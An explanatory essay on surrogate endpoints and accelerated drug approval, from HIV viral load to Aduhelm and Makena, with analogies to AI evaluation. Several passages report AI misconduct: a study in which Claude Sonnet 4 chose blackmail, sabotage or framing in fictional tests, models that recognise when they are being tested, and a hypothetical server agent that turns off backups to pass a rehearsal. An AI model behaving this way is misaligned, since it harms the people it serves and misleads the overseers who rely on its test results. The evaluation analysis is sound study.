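Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a much better surrogate. The FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) describes how the agency came to rely on it. At first, viral load could support only accelerated approval, and full approval required trials that counted illnesses and deaths. Then combination treatment made illness so much rarer that requiring such a trial for every drug was no longer feasible.

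Scientists from companies, universities and government therefore analysed data on more than 5,000 patients from multiple trials. Patients whose viral load fell early in treatment were less likely to get sicker or die, and this held across different drug regimens, stages of disease and treatment histories. In July 1997 an advisory committee agreed that viral load could also support full approval. Under the new standard, a drug could receive accelerated approval if it reduced viral load over 24 weeks, and full approval if it suppressed viral load for at least 48 weeks. The committee also wanted a matching change in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys.

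Viral load probably works so well as a surrogate endpoint because HIV causes the disease and the drugs help patients mainly by suppressing it. The FDA treated viral load as evidence of benefit, not of safety. A drug can suppress HIV and still damage the liver, so most accelerated approvals of HIV drugs also relied on safety data from at least 400 to 500 patients who had taken the drug for about six months.

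Amyloid had much weaker support when the FDA accepted it as a surrogate in 2021. Amyloid plaques are clumps of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and Biogen's drug Aduhelm reduces them. The drug slowed patients' decline in one of Biogen's two Phase 3 trials but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain, according to *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021), a memo from the head of the FDA's neuroscience office to the committee's chair.

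On 7 June 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm on different grounds. It granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid, and officials judged that reduction reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The committee had seen the amyloid data but had not discussed this route to approval. Three of its members resigned after the decision.

In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, defended the approval by pointing out that the drug had reduced amyloid in every study that measured it, and that more than six million Americans had the disease. But if amyloid fell in both Phase 3 trials and patients benefited in only one, a fall in amyloid was not enough to predict a benefit. The FDA required Biogen to run a confirmatory trial, which the company abandoned along with the drug in 2024.

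### Test scores as surrogates

An AI model's test score is also a surrogate. It stands in for whether the model does useful work in practice without causing harm, which takes months to observe, while a test may take an afternoon. Some AI researchers have begun to use the medical vocabulary. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) treats scores of how an agent carries out a task as surrogates in the clinical sense, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes evaluating medical AI in stages modelled on the phases of clinical trials.

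Few developers of medical AI measure patient outcomes directly. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They followed the links to registered trials on the agency's summary pages and searched for published results. Only 34 devices, or 2.5 per cent, had a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. Only three measured a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

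The search could have missed trials that the summary pages did not link to, and a device without a trial may still be useful. Software that finds broken bones as reliably as a radiologist probably helps patients, because doctors already know how to treat a fracture. Accuracy is weaker evidence of benefit if doctors ignore the software's alerts, or if the software finds harmless abnormalities that lead to needless surgery. Most of the devices reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker can then reuse a surrogate that nobody validated for the older device.

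In biology, test scores can be compared directly with practical work. By 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers worried that such models could help novices make dangerous viruses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on difficult biology problems at a computer for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

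*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

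So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Today's models are also far more capable than those of mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current danger.

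Similar models made a large difference on the computer tests and at most a modest one in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next, while experts write the test questions and use the right technical terms. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Test scores become even less reliable when developers train a model on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well, which lowered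 the rate to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This training improved the test score as much as the largest set of dilemmas had, using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an audit.

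The test was therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of one kind of training but a poor guide to another, much as Prentice expected blood pressure to be a valid surrogate for some drugs and not for others. Training on near-copies of the test raised the score but did little to change the model's wider conduct. However, the audit is also a test, and some models can recognise when they are being tested, so good results on both do not prove that a model will behave well in use.

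### The server agent's pass rate

The invented company with the server agent might hope to save time with a test of its own. It replays 500 past incidents on a copy of its systems and counts how many the agent resolves. The old version of the agent resolves 88 per cent, and the new one 94 per cent. The outcome the company cares about is outage minutes, the total time in a year when customers cannot use its service. The company can run the test overnight, but measuring outage minutes takes a year.

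An agent with a higher pass rate could still cause more outages. Each rehearsal begins with a fault and ends when the service is running again, so it measures how well the agent repairs faults, not how often it causes them. An agent that acts more readily might fix more of the rehearsed incidents but also make more changes when nothing is wrong, some of which bring the service down. It might also respond to a full disk by turning off the backups that filled it, and the rehearsal would record a pass.

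*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level correlation to such decisions. The company would treat each change to the agent, such as new instructions or a new tool, as a separate trial. It would randomly assign half its servers to the old version and half to the new one, then record the differences in pass rate and outage minutes. After many trials, it could check whether the changes that raised the pass rate most also reduced outage minutes most. The result would apply only to changes of the same kind, so a record built on new instructions would not validate the test for a new underlying model.

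Even a fairly good test would settle only a few decisions about whether to release a change. Schultzberg gives the example of a customer support agent with a record of 200 past changes, where a change's effect on the test score explains 60 per cent of the variation in its effect on real customers. Under the paper's formulas, a team that accepts a 5 per cent risk of releasing a change that doesn't help or makes things worse would need a gain of about 3.8 percentage points on the test. Only about 7 per cent of changes would gain that much, and another 2 or 3 per cent would score badly enough to be ruled out. The remaining nine in ten would still need a live trial.

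Random error can also make a good test look bad. In a simple analysis of the measured effects in the same illustration, the test would appear to explain only 24 per cent of the variation, because both effects are estimated with error. But some tests really are weak. When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 experiments from the archive of the website Upworthy, the test results predicted so little that every change needed a live trial.

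Another problem for the company is that outages are rare. If it has twelve a year, about six will fall on each half of its servers. Even if a new version halved the number of outages, the company would need about eight years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A hundred similar companies that used the same agent and pooled their records could do it in about a month. A company on its own could use an intermediate endpoint, such as how many incidents recur within a week of the agent's repair. These recurrences are real failures rather than rehearsed ones, and they are much more common than outages.

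Under the agent's licence, the pass rate should count as a candidate surrogate until someone has validated it. A new version's score can determine whether it enters the first stage, but it can't replace any of the 30, 300 or 3,000 clean results that the stages require. The people who train the agent should not have access to the rehearsed incidents, and the company should add new ones based on each year's real failures.

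If the company eventually validates the test and starts releasing some changes based on the pass rate alone, it will stop collecting the data that could show the test no longer works. Schultzberg proposes picking some of those changes at random and putting them through a live trial.

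## Conditional approval and the duty to confirm

A company that doubts its test of a server agent can wait for live results, but patients with a fatal disease often can't wait for proof that a drug helps, which may take years. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, lets them have a drug based on its effect on a surrogate, a measure reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The sponsor must still confirm the benefit in a trial.

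Patients who take such a drug accept a greater than usual risk that it won't help them, and doctors know less about its dangers because the early trials are small and short. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to full approval. The trials supporting the accelerated approvals had a median of 143 patients. By the rule of three, a side effect that no one had in a trial of that size could still affect about 2 per cent of later patients.

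### From the AIDS crisis to the 1992 rule

In October 1988 the activist group ACT UP protested at the FDA's headquarters over the slow approval of AIDS drugs. A week later, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, the agency announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses based on Phase 2 results. In 1991 it approved the HIV drug ddI because patients' CD4 cell counts rose slightly on ddI but kept falling on the older drug AZT. The trial had not yet shown whether the patients on ddI stayed healthier.

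The next drug, ddC, had weaker data and could cause crippling nerve pain. Mark Harrington of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), an AIDS activist organisation, sat with the FDA's advisory committee in April 1992 and voted for approval "because of the desperate need for new treatments". He later judged in *On a Darkling Plain* that ddI's benefits were short-lived and that ddC had none.

The FDA proposed a general rule that same month and issued it in December as *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). One commenter had suggested the name "conditional approval". The agency refused because the point was acceleration, "not the imposition of conditions", and the drugs would have full approval for marketing. Another commenter feared that insurers would refuse to pay for a drug that seemed half experimental. An FDA official nevertheless described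 the scheme in a later speech as approval "on a conditional basis". Legally, though, the drugs are fully approved from the first day, as *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* points out.

A more serious objection was that the rule allowed "belief rather than evidence" to support a conclusion that a drug works. The FDA answered that sponsors would still need adequate, well-controlled trials to prove an effect on the surrogate, but that whether the surrogate predicts a benefit would be "inevitably a matter of judgment". The agency itself saw a reason for caution in the heart rhythm drugs that suppressed extra beats but killed patients.

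The FDA also expected that confirmatory trials would usually be underway when it approved a drug. This was true of ddI and ddC, whose trials were nearly finished under the oversight of a government institute. But TAG soon complained that Roche, the maker of ddC, had not done further studies it had promised. In 1994 TAG urged the FDA to demand much larger trials of the next class of HIV drugs, which made the group very unpopular with other activists, who wanted the drugs at once. One doctor remarked that ACT UP was talking about access and TAG about answers, and Harrington came to think that patients had needed both.

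### The conditions in law

Congress wrote accelerated approval into the drug law in 1997, and the current text is section 506(c), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition. It must also have an effect on one of two things:

- a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, or
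- a clinical endpoint that investigators can measure earlier than irreversible harm or death, and that is reasonably likely to predict an effect on these or another clinical benefit.

When deciding whether to grant accelerated approval, the FDA considers how severe and how common the condition is and whether patients have alternatives. The regulations, which begin at section 314.500 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also require the drug to offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011) gives the example of a drug for patients who cannot tolerate the available treatment.

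Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the sponsor must study the drug further after approval wherever the link between surrogate and benefit is uncertain. The studies must be adequate and well controlled, and the sponsor must carry them out "with due diligence". Under the statute, which is looser, the FDA "may" require such a study and must publish its reasons if it doesn't. The FDA can also require the sponsor to submit its advertising at least 30 days before using it. The agency can withdraw approval if the sponsor neglects the study, the study fails, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the advertising is misleading.

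Several other programmes speed up a drug's development or review without changing what the sponsor has to prove. Under priority review, the FDA aims to decide in about six months instead of ten. Under a fast track designation, staff can start reviewing parts of an application before the rest arrives. If early clinical results suggest a substantial improvement, a drug can be designated a breakthrough therapy, and senior staff then advise the sponsor throughout development. A drug can receive any of these as well as accelerated approval. Of the 102 cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied, 81 per cent had priority review.

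Patients can also get an unapproved drug outside a trial. During the AIDS crisis, many did so through a scheme called parallel track, under which companies could not charge for the drugs. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers* says 16,000 people took ddI this way, and argues that a much larger trial would have shown in six months, instead of three years, whether it worked. Parallel track widened exposure but produced very little evidence. Accelerated approval was supposed to widen exposure and produce evidence, which is why the confirmatory trial matters so much.

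### What happens if nobody acts

American, European and Japanese regulators all approve some products before their benefit is certain, but the approvals end in different ways.

| Place | Form of approval | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerated approval | It continues |
| European Union | Conditional marketing authorisation | It lapses after one year |
| Japan | Conditional, time-limited approval of regenerative medicines | It lapses after a fixed term of at most seven years |

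In the European Union, a company with a conditional authorisation must apply for renewal every year and report on the studies it is required to do. If it applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until officials decide. In Japan, the company must apply for full approval before its conditional approval expires and submit the data it has collected from patients since the product went on sale.

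The first two Japanese products to lose conditional approval did so in 2024. HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells that surgeons place on a failing heart, had been on the market since 2015 on the basis of a seven-patient trial with no control group. Recruitment was slow, and the government extended the five-year term. When the maker, Terumo, applied for full approval, an expert panel found that the data did not show the product worked. Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, won a five-year approval in 2019. Its maker, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval after results in later patients did not match the early ones.

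HeartSheet stayed on the market for almost nine years even though its Japanese approval had an expiry date. European renewals can also become routine. Regulators renewed the authorisation of Translarna, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, year after year from 2014. The European Medicines Agency recommended against renewal in 2023, but the European Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025.

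Expiry changes who suffers when evidence is missing. An American sponsor with an unfinished trial keeps selling its drug until the FDA makes a case for withdrawing it, whereas a Japanese sponsor with nothing to submit loses the product unless an official formally acts to keep it on the market. A useful drug could therefore disappear because its trial was slow, although a regulator can prevent that by extending the term.

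China has tried to limit the length of confirmatory trials rather than the approval itself. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, the Chinese regulator proposed in 2023 that these trials should normally take no more than four years. The US FDA had allowed more than five years for about a third of the trials in the comparison.

### How often the benefit is confirmed

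Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. Of these, 54 per cent had been converted to full approval by the FDA, 13 per cent had been withdrawn and 32 per cent were still pending. More than half of the pending approvals had been granted less than about four years earlier. The group, which campaigns for faster cancer treatments, takes the figures as a sign that the programme works.

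Conversion doesn't always mean that patients live longer or feel better. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) summarises a JAMA study in which Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 (63 per cent), while 22 per cent were off the market and 15 per cent were unresolved. Only 20 (43 per cent) had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so the FDA converted at least nine without that evidence.

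The gap arises because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. Liu's team also looked at 48 conversions among all the cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 40 per cent of them on longer survival, 44 per cent on how long patients went without their cancer growing, and most of the rest on tumour shrinkage. Some of the drugs converted on a surrogate may well lengthen lives, but patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides a difference in survival.

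Outside cancer, fewer accelerated approvals have been resolved. Liu and colleagues counted 50 such approvals from 2013 to 2024, according to AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025). The FDA had converted 19 to full approval, and three were off the market. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and seven of the 19 used the same endpoint as the original approval. Repeating a measurement can show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but not that the measurement predicts anything patients care about.

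Many confirmatory trials also finish late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed 278 accelerated approvals in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had missed an original completion date, four of them by five to nearly twelve years. From 2018 to 2021 the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs that accounted for these 35 approvals.

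In January 2025, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* followed up with a closer look at 24 drugs. The FDA had approved three of them despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees, and for two of those three it had relied on analyses that were not in the sponsor's original plan. Two of the three are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation lapsed in May 2026.

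It is less clear whether confirmation is getting faster. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) cite an analysis in which the average time to convert a cancer approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu's team found that it rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. Part of the reported fall may be due to the average leaving out drugs that have not yet been converted. A drug approved in 2022 is included only if it was converted by the end of 2024, which means it took less than three years. Both analyses found that the time to withdrawal fell from more than nine years to between three and four.

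*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates what about 179,000 Medicare patients gained from taking cancer drugs before the early approvals were confirmed or withdrawn. About 45 per cent received a drug that lengthens survival for their cancer, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three uses of three drugs accounted for 68 per cent of the gain, and most early approvals added few or no years.

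### Imatinib

Imatinib (Gleevec), which blocks the abnormal enzyme that drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, was one of the great successes of accelerated approval. The FDA approved it this way in May 2001 because it cleared leukaemic cells from the blood and bone marrow of patients whose earlier treatment had failed.

IRIS, a large randomised trial comparing imatinib with the standard treatment, had already completed enrolment, taking in 1,106 newly diagnosed patients between June 2000 and January 2001. Half received imatinib and half received interferon with a second drug. After 18 months, doctors could no longer find the leukaemia's abnormal chromosome in about 76 per cent of the imatinib group, compared with 14 per cent of the other group. After ten years, about 83 per cent of those who had started on imatinib were alive.

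Most of the comparison group had switched to imatinib by then, so the trial could never measure exactly how many years the drug added. That hardly mattered because the effect was so large, but a trial of a drug that improves survival by a few months needs a comparison group that stays intact.

### Why the trial lags

Once a drug is on sale, a patient who joins a placebo-controlled trial risks getting a placebo instead of a drug their doctor could prescribe. Recruitment typically falls as a result, and the problem is worse for rare diseases, which have few patients.

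Sponsors also have less reason to hurry. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has an even chance of failing its confirmatory trial. A year's delay preserves $200 million in sales if the drug is going to fail, so the expected value of that delay is about $100 million. If the drug is going to pass, a prompt result may add little revenue, because patients can already buy it. Treatment Action Group (1995) made this argument, warning that companies had a financial interest in avoiding large trials with clinical endpoints if all the bad news came from those trials. Nearly three decades later, Deshmukh and colleagues found that manufacturers still "face few consequences for delays", according to HCPLive.

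Sponsors of good drugs do have something to gain from conversion. In Liu's cancer study, 63 per cent of conversions were for a different use from the original, usually a broader one that brings more patients and more sales. That may help explain why Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a proven survival benefit converted in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. They advise doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign, though a trial can also run late because the disease is rare or progresses slowly.

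Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long the wait can last. Patients with the disease make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 per cent of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. The agency approved Exondys 51 in 2016 although it produced less than 1 per cent. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 the company published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. Neither had significantly improved patients' ability to climb stairs, but Sarepta said it would still seek full approval for them.

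### What "underway" means

More than a year after approval, some sponsors had enrolled no patients or had not settled on a trial plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Congress tried to fix these delays in December 2022 with section 3210 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA must now set the conditions of the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug, which may include enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date. It may refuse approval until the trial is underway. Sponsors now report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and if a sponsor neglects the conditions, the FDA can use a new, faster procedure to withdraw approval.

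The agency used its power before it had defined "underway". According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*, it rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab in March 2024 over enrolment in the confirmatory trials, and a company executive complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant.

An answer came in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft published that January. A trial generally counts as underway if it meets three tests:

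1. Its target completion date is consistent with diligent work, given the trial's design and aims.
2. The sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
3. Enrolment has begun.

For the second test, the FDA considers how fast patients are enrolling and how many hospitals are taking part, and it asks the sponsor to propose benchmarks in advance. Patients in a preliminary dose-finding phase don't count towards enrolment. If approval is likely to leave the trial short of patients, the agency may require full enrolment first. This risk is greatest when the trial recruits patients who could get the drug by prescription, and smaller when it studies an earlier stage of the disease, as IRIS did. A single trial can also support accelerated approval with early results on the surrogate, then follow the same patients to show whether they benefit.

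The FDA may make exceptions, such as for a drug against an infection that is not currently spreading or for some very rare diseases. Barth syndrome, a genetic heart and muscle disorder, has fewer than 150 known patients in the United States. Stealth BioTherapeutics, which makes Forzinity to treat the disorder, planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster review that it would receive only if the drug was approved. A strict rule would have required the company to start the trial before it had that money. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and expected enrolment to start in early 2026.

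In May 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft, which is not binding, but the agency can require an early start under the statute regardless. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the trial was already running at approval and 5.59 years when it was not. Sponsors that start early may also have better drugs or more money, so forcing the others to start early will probably save less time than this difference suggests.

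### A conditional licence for the server agent

Suppose the invented company's agent has completed the third stage of its ladder. It has resolved 3,000 incidents on ordinary servers without a serious failure, and it fixes about as many faults on the first attempt as the engineers do. The company would like to give it most of the work but doesn't know whether its repairs last, since a bad one may take weeks to fail. A conditional licence would let the agent start now while the company finds out.

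| Term | What the licence contains |
|---|---|
| Permission | One copy resolves four-fifths of incidents on ordinary servers, and engineers review its work the next day |
| Named outcome | The share of incidents that recur within 90 days of the repair |
| Comparison | Engineers handle a randomly chosen fifth of incidents |
| Progress reports | Every three months, with the number of incidents on each side |
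| Completion date | The end of the eleventh month |
| Expiry | After twelve months the agent must ask before every change, unless someone outside its team renews the licence |

The comparison is already running when the licence begins, because random assignment continues from the third stage, with only the engineers' share changing, from half to a fifth. Its named outcome differs from the results that earned the agent its licence. Otherwise the company could confirm one first-attempt repair rate with another, which would repeat the flaw in the FDA's weaker conversions.

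The company has to decide in advance what result is good enough. It might renew only if the data rule out, at the usual confidence level, a recurrence rate more than two percentage points above the engineers'. This leaves the burden of proof with the agent's team, so too little data means no renewal.

The agent's chance of passing depends heavily on the share of incidents left to the engineers. Suppose the company has 1,500 incidents a month and counts the first eight months, or 12,000 incidents, so that each has 90 days to recur before the results are due. If a tenth of repairs fail whoever does them, an agent exactly as good as the engineers would pass about 95 per cent of the time with an even split, 83 per cent with a fifth left to the engineers, and 59 per cent with a tenth. Cutting the engineers' share from half to a fifth lowers the agent's chance fairly little, but below a fifth a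 good agent may lose its licence for lack of evidence.

The company will let the licence expire only if it can cope with the consequences. If its engineers have left or forgotten how the systems work, it will renew the licence regardless of the data. Handling 300 incidents a month keeps the engineers in the comparison group in practice, and they can train others if the agent's role has to be reduced.

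### Keeping the comparison once everyone relies on the agent

Recruitment slows drug trials because patients can refuse a placebo. The company avoids this problem because its trial runs on servers, but an engineer with a stubborn fault at three in the morning will be tempted to call in the agent, even on the comparison servers that are meant to run without it.

Such switching makes a poor agent look better. Suppose 13 per cent of the agent's repairs fail and 10 per cent of the engineers' do. If the engineers quietly hand 30 per cent of their incidents to the agent, the failure rate for incidents assigned to engineers rises to 10.9 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.1, close to the limit for renewal. The company should allow switching in an emergency but record every case. The licence should set a maximum share of switched incidents, above which the results can't be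 used to support renewal.

The company's records from the year before the agent arrived would be a weak substitute for a comparison group. After the randomised part of a Forzinity trial came out negative, Stealth compared patients who continued on the drug with historical records of untreated ones, and the FDA recommended a new trial. Historical comparisons are even weaker for servers, because the software, the traffic and the kinds of fault all change within a year.

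Eventually the company may find it too costly to leave even a fifth of incidents to people. AIDS researchers faced a similar problem in the mid-1990s, when they could not ask patients to give up the drugs they already took. In a trial of the new drug ritonavir, Harrington recalls, the maker let patients take almost any of the older drugs they wanted and then randomly added either ritonavir or a placebo. The company could test new permissions the same way. The agent would work on every incident, but a new permission, such as deleting old data, would apply only to a random half of the servers until the results were in. This would show whether the new permission does harm but not whether the agent is better than an engineer, so the company should settle that question while engineers still handle some of the incidents.

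The licence should also cover only one version of the agent. If the company replaces the underlying model in the fifth month, it will have less than a year's evidence on each version by the completion date. It could keep the licensed version until the results are in, or send the new one back to the first stage and run the old one alongside it. Either way, it gives up some of the benefit of a better model, much as patients in a control group wait for a drug that may turn out to work.

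## Makena, from approval in 2011 to withdrawal in 2023

Doctors gave Makena, a weekly hormone injection, to pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, to lower the chance of another. The FDA granted it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011. Some confirmatory trials never finish, but Makena's did, and it found no benefit. The drug's maker announced the result in March 2019, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 6 April 2023.

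The FDA first approved Makena's active ingredient, hydroxyprogesterone caproate, in 1956 for other hormonal conditions, six years before the law required proof that a drug works. Its manufacturer discontinued it in the 1990s.

### The Meis trial

Between 1999 and 2002, a government research network tested the drug at 19 American university centres. In *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* (2003), Paul Meis and colleagues reported on 463 women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously had a spontaneous premature birth. The trial randomly assigned 310 women to the drug and 153 to an oil placebo. Births before 37 weeks, the usual definition of premature, occurred in 36.3 per cent of the women on the drug and 54.9 per cent of those on placebo.

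The difference was so large that the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping early, based on results from the first 351 women. Trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the benefit, because they are most likely to stop when chance has inflated the result.

The placebo group also did unusually badly. According to *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), from FDA's drug centre (CDER), the investigators had expected 37 per cent of women on placebo to deliver early and hoped the drug would cut that to 25 per cent. The women on the drug delivered early about as often as the investigators had expected women on placebo to. More than a quarter of all participants came from one centre, the University of Alabama.

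The evidence on the babies was mixed. Meis and colleagues found less bowel disease, less bleeding in the brain and less need for extra oxygen among babies in the drug group, but they had not named any of these outcomes in advance as a test of whether the drug worked. At the FDA's request, the company later combined death and five serious complications into one index. On this index, 11.9 per cent of babies in the drug group died or had a complication, against 17.2 per cent in the placebo group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Losses before birth were slightly more common in the drug group. Sibai, Saade and colleagues (2020), in *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*, count five miscarriages on the drug and none on placebo. When miscarriages, stillbirths and newborn deaths are combined, 6.1 per cent of women on the drug lost a baby, against 7.2 per cent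 of those on placebo.

### Why the date of delivery counted

The date of delivery counted as an intermediate clinical endpoint because babies born earlier generally do worse, so a drug that delays birth should help them.

The FDA's reviewers had two doubts about this reasoning. First, a few more weeks in the womb matter a great deal to a baby who would otherwise be born at 27 weeks, but the benefit was less clear at 35 or 36 weeks, where the FDA found the drug's effect in the Meis trial most evident. Second, the reviewers pointed out that nobody fully understands why premature labour starts. If it is sometimes a response to harmful conditions in the womb, a drug that delays birth keeps the baby in those conditions for longer. The baby would then be born later but in worse health, which is the failure that Prentice's criterion is meant to exclude.

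When the company first applied in 2006, an advisory committee voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for harm to the baby. It accepted birth before 35 weeks by 13 to 8 and birth before 32 weeks by 20 to 1. But the Meis results for those earlier cutoffs were barely statistically significant, which was too weak for approval based on a single trial. The agency twice declined to approve the drug.

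By the third round, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born between 34 and 37 weeks have more health problems than full-term babies. The drug centre now accepted a reduction in births before 37 weeks as reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It approved Makena on the same trial it had twice found insufficient, with no new evidence about the drug itself.

### What approval did to the price and the trial

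Doctors were already using the drug before the FDA approved Makena. After Meis and colleagues published in 2003, specialist pharmacies began compounding the injection, or making it to order, for roughly $10 to $20 a dose. KV Pharmaceutical, which took over Makena from Hologic, the sponsor at the time of approval, set the list price at $1,500 a dose, although the government had paid for the drug's main trial. A woman might need 20 injections, so one pregnancy could cost $30,000 instead of a few hundred dollars.

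Doctors and senators protested. On 30 March 2011 the FDA said it did not intend to act against pharmacies that kept compounding the drug, and two days later KV cut the price to $690. The company filed for bankruptcy the following year. Makena later passed to AMAG Pharmaceuticals and then to Covis Pharma.

Approval also made the confirmatory trial, PROLONG, much harder to run in the United States. The first woman joined on 12 November 2009, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *PROLONG study contradicts earlier findings*. The FDA expected recruiting Americans to become harder once doctors could prescribe Makena, so it asked for only a tenth of the 1,700 participants to come from the United States and Canada. The sponsor recruited there first, then expanded to Europe. Sibai and colleagues explain that American doctors regarded the drug as standard care and were reluctant to have their patients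 randomly assigned to a placebo.

Most of PROLONG's 391 American participants joined in the 15 months before the FDA approved Makena. Of the 1,708 women who took part, 621 were in Russia and 420 in Ukraine. The sponsor needed more than seven years after approval to complete the trial, and the last visit took place on 8 October 2018. Starting a trial before approval therefore does not guarantee that it will finish quickly.

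*17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*, by Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues (2020), reported the trial's full results. The drug did not improve either of the two main outcomes, which were birth before 35 weeks and an index of death and serious complications in newborns.

| Outcome | Meis, drug | Meis, placebo | PROLONG, drug | PROLONG, placebo |
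|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 36.3% | 54.9% | 23% | 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 20.6% | 30.7% | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 11.4% | 19.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

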